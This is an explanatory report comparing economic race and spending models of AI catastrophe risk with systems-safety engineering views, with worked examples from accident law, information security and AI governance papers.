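# Is Safety Bought or Built? Systems Safety and Spending-Based Models of AI Risk

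## Two ways of thinking about where safety comes from

Safety is freedom from losses that people are unwilling to accept, such as deaths, injuries, wrecked equipment or poisoned land. Researchers explain where it comes from in two ways. Economists and game theorists who model the development of artificial intelligence usually treat safety as an input that a company can buy, and the more it buys, the lower the probability of a catastrophe. Safety engineers and sociologists who study accidents treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its machines, software, operators, managers and regulators. In their view, the size of a safety budget is a poor guide to how safe the system is.

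If safety is an input, a government can reduce the risk from AI by requiring or subsidizing more spending on it. But if safety is a property of the whole system, two companies with equal safety budgets can run very different risks, so a regulator would also need to know who has the authority to stop a release and whether warnings reach that person.

### Safety as an input

The input picture starts from a trade-off between taking precautions and building a more capable product, because a developer has limited money, staff and computing power (usually called "compute"). The International AI Safety Report (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes how firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind rivals that put speed first, for example because extra testing delays a release.

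A *race model* is a formal model in which several developers compete to finish first and each chooses how much safety effort to make. *Safety effort* is a single number (money, compute or level of precaution) that represents everything a developer does for safety. The *risk function* is the formula that turns this number into a probability of catastrophe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the founding model of this kind. Each team picks a level of precaution between zero and one, and a lower level makes the team faster. The winner's level is the probability that its AI turns out well. Armstrong et al. found that if teams act rationally, hostility between them raises the danger, as does adding teams in most cases. They were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

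*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) later modelled safety as a literal purchase. Developers buy compute at a market price and divide it between safety and performance, so the model can be used to study subsidies. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, but a large enough subsidy to one developer can push the probability close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be careful.

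Economists are still building models like this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a laboratory working at full speed puts half of its compute into research on more capable models and 5 percent into safety. In the paper's illustrative scenario, racing carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Raising every laboratory's safety share to 25 percent lowers that to about 54 percent, while a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to about 4 percent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) leaves out catastrophes and applies the same thinking to smaller harms, such as unqualified legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot. It measures safety investment by the number of data points that firms collect for safety training.

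### Safety as a property of a whole system

Safety engineers define their terms differently from ordinary usage. The definitions below come from *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

An *accident* is an unplanned or undesired event that results in a loss. The people with a stake in the system decide which losses count, and these don't have to involve injuries. For example, the planners of a space probe might count losing its scientific data or contaminating a distant moon with microbes from Earth.

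A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions in the surroundings are bad enough. For example, an aircraft flying too close to a mountain is a hazard, but the mountain itself is not. Likewise, two aircraft in the air are a hazard only if they are closer together than the minimum separation, since an air traffic system cannot do its job without aircraft in the air. Leveson defines the term this narrowly to limit it to things designers can act on, such as how close an aircraft gets to a mountain. Economists use the same word for a rate. In Gan's model, it is the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet, and a rate of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. From here on, "hazard rate" means this rate and "hazard" alone means the dangerous state.

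A *component failure* occurs when a part does not, or cannot, perform its intended function. Many accidents involve one, but some do not. A driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes worked as designed. Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for a loss in which each part meets its own requirements but the combination is dangerous. In a hospital, for example, a laboratory can analyse a sample correctly and a physician can reason correctly from the patient's record, but the patient can still be harmed because the result was not transferred correctly to that record.

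*Reliability* is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions. It is easy to confuse with safety, and Leveson uses the example of a gun to distinguish them. A gun fired in an empty desert, with nobody around for hundreds of miles, is both reliable and safe. The same gun fired in a crowded shopping mall is just as reliable but not safe. *Safety-III*, Leveson's paper on applying systems engineering to healthcare, states, "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not." She concedes in the earlier book that this simplifies a little, because heat or magnetic interference can affect how reliably a part works. Still, an engineer can define and measure a part's reliability on its own, whereas its safety is defined only in the context where it is used.

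The two properties can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, the higher pressure can do more damage. Reliability still has value. The assurance company DNV argues for the systems view in its essay *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, but accepts that reliable components and backups can be important for safety. It objects only to treating them as sufficient.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI. They regard a model's benchmark scores and its "alignment" (roughly, its tendency to do what its developers intend) as properties of a component, necessary for safety but not enough to establish it. They also refuse to treat hypothetical future AI as a disaster in itself, which is the case most race models address. The two camps therefore differ partly because they have different losses in mind.

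### Emergent properties and money

Engineers summarize this view by calling safety an *emergent property*, which means that it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be determined by examining each part separately. Leveson's first example is the shape of an apple, which has no meaning at the level of the apple's cells. Her second is a valve in a chemical plant. A technician can test on a bench whether the valve opens when it should, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what flows through it and what the rest of the plant is doing.

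Philosophers have sometimes meant something much stronger by emergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad held in 1925 that the characteristic properties of an emergent whole could not be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* warns that scientists and philosophers use the word in different ways. The engineers need only a modest version. Leveson accepts that the apple's cells eventually explain its shape, and Kroll and colleagues treat emergence as a question of which level of description is simpler. In this sense, an emergent property can be orderly and predictable if one studies the whole system.

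So calling safety "emergent" does not by itself mean that money cannot buy it. A traffic jam is emergent, since no single car contains one, yet a city can spend money to shorten it. Money can improve safety in the same way. Hospitals deliver drugs, oxygen and liquid food through tubes, and a nurse who connects the wrong pair can kill a patient. The danger lies in the relation between the tubes, and a hospital can remove it by buying incompatible connectors for the different kinds of tube. Universal connectors are cheaper, Leveson notes, so a hospital with a larger budget can more easily afford the safer design.

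But cheaper safety measures can be more effective. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, count redundancy, meaning duplicate parts that take over when one fails, among the most costly and least effective ways of designing for safety. They argue that the most cost-effective methods often make a system simpler. Both camps can agree that money affects safety, but they disagree about how much an observer learns from the amount spent.

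### The four claims in dispute

That disagreement is about four claims. The input picture relies on them being at least approximately true, and the systems picture gives reasons to doubt each one. The rest of the report tests them.

1. One number can sum up everything a developer does for safety.
2. More safety effort always lowers risk.
3. The same spending gives the same risk in any organization.
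4. Safety, once bought, stays bought.

The single number is a level of precaution in Armstrong and colleagues' model, compute in Jensen and colleagues', and data points in Tsoy's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, simplify the most. In their game between two firms, one rising threshold represents the state of safety, whether that means alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed it. A modeller can defend this simplification by assuming that developers spend each dollar where it does the most good, which would make total spending a fair guide to the level of protection. Systems engineers object that precautions interact. An alarm does little good if nobody who hears it is allowed to shut the plant down, and adding the cost of the alarm to the cost of the training course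 will not reveal that. Leveson is also wary of the models' output, a calculated probability. She suggests that people may understand risk better in other ways, and she describes the accuracy of such figures for complex systems as controversial.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more safety effort lowers risk by construction, because the probability of disaster is whatever risk the winner's precautions don't remove. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's spending on performance can make safety harder to achieve, but more compute for safety always helps if performance stays the same. Real safeguards can also cause harm. The designers of the automatic collision-warning system on most commercial aircraft had to consider that it might contribute to a near miss or to a controlled manoeuvre into the ground. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had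 added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A defender of the models can answer that a harmful safeguard does not count as safety effort. That is fair, but it makes the claim true by definition. It also leaves open how a budget turns into precautions that work, and a government that sets a spending target can observe only the budget.

A model can include differences between organizations without including differences in how well their safeguards work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ in ability, but a given level of precaution protects every team equally well. Jensen and colleagues' model is a partial exception, because each developer can have its own productivity in turning compute into safety. The modeller has to supply those productivities, though, and the model doesn't explain why one firm gets more safety from its compute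 than another.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It argues that an organization can comply fully with every safety process and still drift toward disaster, because schedule pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution, and each uneventful launch or release makes the next approval easier. If this argument is right, the same test, at the same cost, protects one firm better than another, depending on who can act on the result. But the paper chose three famous disasters, and it acknowledges that such cases show how the drift works, not how often it ends in failure. The size of the effect, which a modeller would need, is still unknown.

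The idea that safety lasts once it is bought is clearest in Gan's model, where safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard rate at every later level of capability. The threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise never falls, and it rises at a constant speed. Danger can still grow in both models, because capabilities may advance faster than safety, but existing protection cannot decay. Leveson thinks protection normally does decay. Following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, she describes how people across an organization adapt to cost pressure, making choices that are each sensible locally but that together weaken the defences. She adds that engineers can predict this drift and, with continuing work, prevent it or catch it early. Protection can also weaken when nobody in the organization changes anything. For example, people tend to move closer to a chemical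 plant for the jobs or the cheap land, and a leak that would once have spread over empty fields then reaches their homes.

How well the claim holds probably depends on what the money bought. A finding about how to train a model does not fade the way a habit of careful inspection does, though it may stop applying once developers build a different kind of model. Gan's assumption is therefore easier to defend for safety research, which his model describes, than for the daily operation of a deployed system.

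## The economic case for treating safety as something bought

Economists treated safety as something people buy long before anyone modelled AI races. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, which distinguishes two ways of spending money to reduce a danger. *Self-protection* lowers the probability of a loss, and *self-insurance* lowers its size if it happens. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, apply the distinction to health, where some measures do both. Exercise and workplace safety measures are self-protection. Monitoring one's health to catch a serious illness early is self-insurance, because it makes the illness less severe.

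Safety effort in the AI race models is self-protection. Ehrlich and Yin assume that each extra dollar spent on self-protection lowers the probability of loss by less than the dollar before, which is plausible if people take the most effective precautions first. Ehrlich and Yin measure spending as an *opportunity cost*, the value of whatever a person gives up, so it can include time as well as money.

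### The model of care

Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, and Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, used the same idea to analyse accident law. Suppose that someone who might injure others spends x on care, that p(x) is the probability of an accident, and that an accident causes a loss of L. The total expected cost to society is

x + p(x)L.

To find the cheapest level of care, differentiate with respect to x and set the result to zero. This gives 1 + p′(x)L = 0, or

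−p′(x)L = 1.

In words, society should keep paying for care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

A leak at a hypothetical chemical plant would do $160 million of damage, and its probability is p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. With no care, the probability is 10 percent and the expected loss is $16 million. The condition becomes 16/(1 + x)² = 1, so the best level of care is $3 million. That lowers the probability to 2.5 percent and the expected loss to $4 million, for a total cost of $7 million. The third million prevents about $1.33 million of expected loss, but a fourth would prevent only $0.8 million. The plant therefore does best by accepting a 2.5 percent chance of a leak, and a leak would not prove that it had spent too little.

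The law can lead the plant to this level of care in two ways. Under strict liability, the plant pays for any harm it causes, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses to spend $3 million. Under a negligence rule, a court sets $3 million as the standard and makes the plant pay for a leak only if it spent less. Meeting the standard then costs $3 million, while spending less has an expected cost of more than $7 million. Shavell assumes that the legal system costs nothing to run and that everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes.

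The advantage of strict liability is that the court only has to measure the harm afterwards, without knowing p(x) or inspecting the safety budget. But the company must be able to pay. A firm with only $40 million to lose would act as if L were $40 million, spend $1 million and leave the risk at 5 percent.

Market competition can sometimes encourage firms to spend on safety, as the threat of being sued does. In a product-liability version of the model on the legal website FindLaw, the full price of a product is its production cost, plus the safety spending on each unit, plus the expected cost of injury. Buyers who know the risk will look for the lowest full price, which rewards firms for spending the right amount on safety. But a firm that skimps on safety can undercut its rivals if buyers can't see the risk, because they will compare only label prices.

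There is good evidence that some safety measures work this way. Since 1999, Dutch law has required burglary-proof windows and doors in all new homes. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, found that the rule lowered the yearly burglary rate in new homes from 1.1 to 0.8 percent, a reduction of 26 percent. They judged that the benefits probably exceed the costs, even though the rule doesn't target the homes most at risk. Because the law applied to every new home, the result doesn't merely reflect cautious people buying better locks. A strong window is an easy case for treating safety as an input, though, since it works without anyone interpreting a warning or deciding to act on it.

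### How much to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend on security relative to the danger. In their model, a firm protects a set of information, such as a customer list. The information's vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds without extra security spending. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack, so the expected loss without extra spending is vL. Spending z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds to S(z, v). Each extra dollar lowers this probability by less than the one before, and no finite amount makes the information perfectly safe. The best level of spending satisfies −S_z L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which S changes as z rises. This is the same condition as in the model of care, written in different notation.

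To go further, Gordon and Loeb had to choose formulas for S. Their first family is v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. The chemical plant above belongs to this family, with α = β = 1. Their second family is v^(αz+1). In both, the best level of spending is never more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss, and it is often much less. In the first family, the ceiling falls to 25 percent when β is 1. The plant should spend $3 million against an expected loss of $16 million, or about 19 percent.

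The second family shows where 1/e comes from. For any given v, spending reduces the remaining risk at a constant proportional rate, r. The total cost is z + vLe^(−rz), which is lowest at z = ln(rvL)/r if security is worth buying at all. Dividing this z by the expected loss, vL, gives optimal spending as a share of that loss. The share is ln(y)/y, where y = rvL, and it peaks at 1/e when y = e. It is smaller on either side of the peak because unproductive spending isn't worth much of the budget and very productive spending achieves enough with a small amount.

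In the second family, for a potential loss L of $400,000 and one value of α, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Gordon and Loeb's example of very vulnerable information is a company's plan to sell one of its business units. So many people may know of the plan that even mild protection would cost too much. This matters when judging safety from a budget, because a budget of zero can mean either that the information is already safe or that it is too exposed to be worth protecting.

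The 37 percent ceiling does not hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. Kjell Hausken produced the first counterexamples, but these broke some of the assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* then presented one that satisfied them all.

Willemson observed that enough money can remove some threats completely. Suppose the probability of a breach starts at v and falls with spending z as v(1 − z/b)^k, reaching zero at b, the cost of complete protection. As k falls towards 2, the best level of spending can come arbitrarily close to half of the expected loss. A small change to the end of the curve brings this example within Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions. If one also drops a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness, k can fall towards 1 and the best level of spending can approach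 100 percent of the expected loss. When k is 1, every dollar removes the same amount of risk until none is left, so a firm with an expected loss of $100 should pay the full $99 if that is what complete protection costs.

The 37 percent ceiling holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the *remaining* risk than the dollar before it. Some good safety measures don't meet this condition. For example, a hospital might replace its universal tube connectors with incompatible ones, ward by ward. If the wards are alike, each replacement removes the same number of dangerous connections, which is a growing share of those that remain. In general, we can say only that a risk-neutral firm should spend less than the loss it expects without protection.

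Neither figure is a guide to how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because people are unlikely to be risk-neutral about them. They suggest that more risk-averse firms would spend more, but Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that greater risk aversion can reduce self-protection, which is spending that makes a loss less likely. Someone who pays for protection and suffers the loss anyway ends up poorer than if they had paid nothing.

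### The reduced-form defence

A systems engineer might object that p(x) leaves out most of what makes an organization safe, such as competent managers, independent reviewers and operators with the authority to stop work. The main reply is that p(x) is a *reduced form*, a formula that relates inputs to outcomes without describing the mechanism between them. It gives the lowest risk that anyone can achieve at a total cost of x. Training, independent review and better management all cost money, so they are already inside x. In symbols, if a is a complete safety plan with cost c(a) and risk P(a), then

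p(x) = the minimum of P(a) over all plans with c(a) ≤ x.

This definition lets a single number represent safety effort even when precautions interact. Suppose a plant has a 10 percent risk of an accident. Installing an alarm and training the operators to shut the plant down cost $1 million each, and either one alone lowers the risk to 9 percent. Together they lower it to 4 percent, because the trained operators hear the alarm in time to act. Spending the second million on another alarm instead would leave the risk at 8.8 percent. The risk function gives the lowest risk achievable at each level of spending, so it is 10 percent for no spending, 9 percent for $1 million and 4 percent for $2 million.

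But the interaction does change the shape of the curve. The second million now reduces the probability of an accident five times as much as the first, which contradicts the usual assumption that returns diminish. If an accident would cost $50 million, the total expected cost is $5 million with no precautions, $5.5 million with one and $4 million with both. A manager who considered one purchase at a time would reject the first and never reach the best plan. The condition −p′(x)L = 1 is unreliable here because it compares only small changes in spending. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that firms often have to buy security in lumps, and treat their smooth curve as an approximation.

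The defence also requires a broad definition of x. Gordon and Loeb count staff time as money, and the revenue a developer gives up by delaying a release for more testing is also an opportunity cost. So x can be very different from the safety budget in a company's accounts. For example, letting a reviewer stop a launch adds almost nothing to the payroll, but the company may lose weeks of sales each time the reviewer does so.

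Most importantly, the defence assumes that the organization spends x well. Somebody has to know which plan is best, and be willing and able to carry it out. A plant that buys two alarms spends the same $2 million as one that buys an alarm and training, but its risk is more than twice as high. The risk function gives the lowest risk that $2 million can buy, and an outsider who knows only the amount spent can't tell how far above that minimum the plant's risk is.

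The economists' models mostly omit this problem. Gordon and Loeb list as a limitation that they did not model conflicts of interest between senior managers and the firm's head of information security. Ehrlich and Yin's basic model leaves out differences in how efficiently people turn spending into protection. These simplifications are reasonable for studying the size of a security budget or the demand for health insurance, but they exclude the differences between organizations that systems engineers consider most important.

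The assumption that money is spent well is probably most realistic when losses are small and frequent. A shop that suffers thefts every month can try a new lock and see whether it helps. A company trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened gets much less feedback, so it could spend badly for years without finding out.

### The price of a year of life

If money buys safety, we should be able to estimate how much different safety measures cost for the benefit they provide. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) uses published estimates to calculate the net cost per year of life saved for 587 measures that reduce the risk of premature death in the United States. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

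| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

These figures support the input picture in one respect, because they show that analysts can put a price on many kinds of safety. They also show why total spending is a poor measure of safety. At the median prices, $1 billion would buy about 53,000 years of life through medical care but only about 360 through the control of toxic substances. This comparison is only an illustration, because few measures can expand indefinitely at the same price. Estimating what a safety budget achieved still requires knowing which measures it paid for.

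Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then used 185 of the measures to estimate that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year with the same money. If that is right, American society as a whole was far from spending its safety money well.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) gives strong reasons to doubt the number. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only eleven of those. Yet Tengs said that the study had assumed no implementation for only twenty of the 185. The study must therefore have counted money as already being spent on at least 59 environmental measures that the agency never implemented. Money that nobody is spending can't be moved elsewhere to save lives. Tengs replied that, according to experts, some measures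 might be partly in use even without a regulation. Heinzerling considers this implausible, since companies rarely take such expensive precautions voluntarily.

Heinzerling's criticisms also apply to the list of prices. The original study sometimes included the same measure several times, with very different estimates from different analysts, so part of the variation comes from disagreement about what a measure costs or achieves. It also ignored benefits other than lives saved, which makes environmental rules look more expensive than they are. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no regulator had ever implemented. The extreme prices are therefore for measures that governments could have bought, and are weak evidence of how badly governments spent their money. Agencies often rejected toxin controls because they expected the costs to exceed the benefits, which is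 the comparison the model of care recommends.

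## How AI models turn safety effort into a probability of catastrophe

The chemical plant in the last section had a risk function, p(x), that gave the probability of a leak for each amount spent on care. Models of AI catastrophe need a similar function, but researchers cannot estimate it from past accidents because no such catastrophe has happened, so they choose a formula and work out how developers or governments would behave if it were correct. Safety effort means caution in some of these formulas and compute, money or time in others.

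### Caution that costs speed

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

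The variable s stands for caution, not money. The only drawback of precautions for a team is that they slow it down. Raising s by 0.1 lowers its score by 0.1, however rich the team is. μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, the teams are almost equally capable, and one that is slightly less careful can overtake the rest.

The teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

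Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All n teams then face the same problem and choose the same level of precautions, s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its precautions by a small amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, while a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
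- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, so the gain and the loss must be equal. This gives se/μ = 1/n, or

s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When e = μ = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent. Raising μ to 2 lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

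Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When e = μ = 1 and each team knows its own capability, the paper's formulas give a risk of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. The figures are the same if every team knows every team's capability. In that case the strongest team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

Adding teams can reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take fewer safety precautions than strong ones. When capability matters enough, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely, and this outweighs the risk from extra competition.

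The percentages depend entirely on e and μ, which nobody has measured for real developers. The directional results are more useful, such as the finding that lower enmity always reduces the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies Armstrong and colleagues' risk function to two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. A moratorium has s = 1, and the paper sets s at 0.85 for a country that races, so a country that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent.

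### Safety made from compute

Jensen and colleagues replace caution with something a developer can buy. Each developer purchases compute and divides it into X_p for performance and X_s for safety. Two formulas turn the compute into results:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is performance, and A and B measure how productive a developer is at each task. The exponents α and β are elasticities: the percentage by which safety or performance rises when the compute devoted to it rises by one percent. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. If θ is 2, a one percent rise in performance lowers s by about two percent.

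In this model, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so it can exceed 1. The probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s), so odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80 percent chance. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the race. With two developers at odds of 4 to 1 each, there is therefore a 64 percent chance that neither causes a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues asked whether cheaper compute makes the race safer. Suppose that each developer responds to a lower price by buying k times as much compute for both purposes. The extra safety compute multiplies s by k^α. The extra performance compute multiplies p by k^β, which multiplies s by k^(−θβ). Overall, s changes by a factor of

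k^(α − θβ).

Safety falls if θ is greater than α/β. When developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely under the same condition.

In the paper's main example, α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. If θ is 2, quadrupling both kinds of compute halves the odds of safety. A developer that started with odds of 4 to 1 would then have odds of 2 to 1, and its risk would rise from 20 to 33 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same expansion would lower its risk to about 15 percent. Because the same increase in safety spending can accompany either a rise or a fall in risk, a regulator can't judge the risk from the safety budget alone, even in a model that treats safety as a purchase.

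The condition on θ explains why a modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, even though a large enough subsidy to one developer can make it as unlikely as the government wants. The result for large subsidies requires that developers lose something in a disaster, and it assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. It need not hold if a developer benefits from performance itself, for example because it wants advanced AI sooner.

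Smaller subsidies require more care. A government might want to help whichever developer takes safety more seriously, which in this model means the one that believes safety is harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues found that this lowers the risk of disaster if the developers' beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are closer together, the same subsidy often raises the risk.

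These results are less certain than algebraic proofs. The model is too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues computed equilibria for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tested. The formula for safety also has less evidence behind it than the one for performance. Many experiments show that performance follows a power law in compute, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that safety has been studied far less. They cite two studies in which scores on some safety benchmarks followed a similar law. However, s represents the probability of avoiding a disaster, which is different from a benchmark score.

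### How much a society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, leaves out the race. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much income people should give up to make extinction less likely. If each of N people spends x, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. The baseline is 1 percent, which people face once, at the end of a ten-year period.
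- φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove. The baseline is one half, so even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5 percent.
- α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on the problem. The baseline is again one half, and each further year of GDP halves what remains.

As in the model of care, people should keep spending until the consumption they give up is worth as much as the extra chance of survival. Jones values an American life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations in the baseline.

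Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (share of GDP per year) |
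|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The best level of spending is lower than in the baseline whether spending is more or less effective, as in Gordon and Loeb's model of information security.

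The spending levels appear too high, given Jones's other numbers. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person. Annual GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. The likely cause of the mismatch is that the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but seems to include only one year's cost when it compares the cost with the value of a life. If both calculations cover all ten years, the first dollar of spending in the baseline prevents only about 40 cents of expected loss, and the best budget is zero. Including one future generation triples the value at stake, which raises this to about $1.25 and makes some spending worthwhile again. The case for a large budget therefore depends more heavily on a high initial risk, effective spending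 or concern for future people than the headline figures suggest.

The effectiveness of spending is also an assumption. Jones acknowledges the uncertainty, and in the simulations, spending a year's GDP on safety removes anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the removable risk. But this range isn't based on data about what safety spending has achieved.

### Safety knowledge that accumulates

Gan returns to the race and adds time. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period, and it lasts 18 months if laboratories work at full speed. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. At each moment the hazard rate is

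[h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and it accumulates with every month of use. Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, so k(F)Ḟ is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion. Adding up the hazard rate over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the main scenario H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

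Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month when a laboratory puts 5 percent of its compute into safety. A year of this adds about 1.03 to S and cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability by 64 percent. For any other safety share, z, Gan multiplies the rate of learning by

½ + ½√(z/5%).

Half of the normal rate of learning requires no compute dedicated to safety, so a laboratory that used none would still learn at half that rate. The other half depends on safety compute and has diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

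When every laboratory has a safety share of 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The laboratories respond to the lower danger by raising the share of compute they put into capability research from 50 to 75 percent. If they had kept it at 50 percent, the same equations would give a risk of about 46 percent, so the increase cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

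Slowing the race does much more. With the safety share still at 5 percent, the common pace that maximizes the laboratories' joint profits stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 5.8 percent. Raising the safety share to 25 percent lowers it only a little further, to 4.1 percent, because S grows every month even when the share is small. After 69 months, the 5 percent share has reduced the hazard rate at any given capability by more than 99 percent. Safety in this model therefore depends on time as well as compute. The benefit of delay depends on how much people learn while they wait, and a delay in which they learned nothing would only prolong the danger.

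The numbers describe a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. The 75 percent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. So is the 40 percent figure for a world in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The model's assumption about how much safety research achieves is therefore based largely on the forecasters' opinion. Gan also runs a version in which full-speed development has a 25 percent risk and a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent.

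In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a single laboratory whose regulator can take compute for safety work from customers or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers and doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any advance in capability. The model has no rival laboratories, so nobody responds to better safety by racing harder.

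These figures assume that the productivity of safety research is known. The companion paper also considers a regulator who has to set a rule before learning how productive it is, and finds that committing to fixed shares of compute has little downside unless safety work also advances capability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan asks what a government can guarantee under this uncertainty. A government might want to promise that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling, such as 1 percent, and that development will not fall too far behind schedule. Meeting the ceiling requires a minimum stock of safety knowledge by the deadline, so the government can guarantee both only if it knows that safety research is productive enough to build that stock in time.

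### Models with other safety variables

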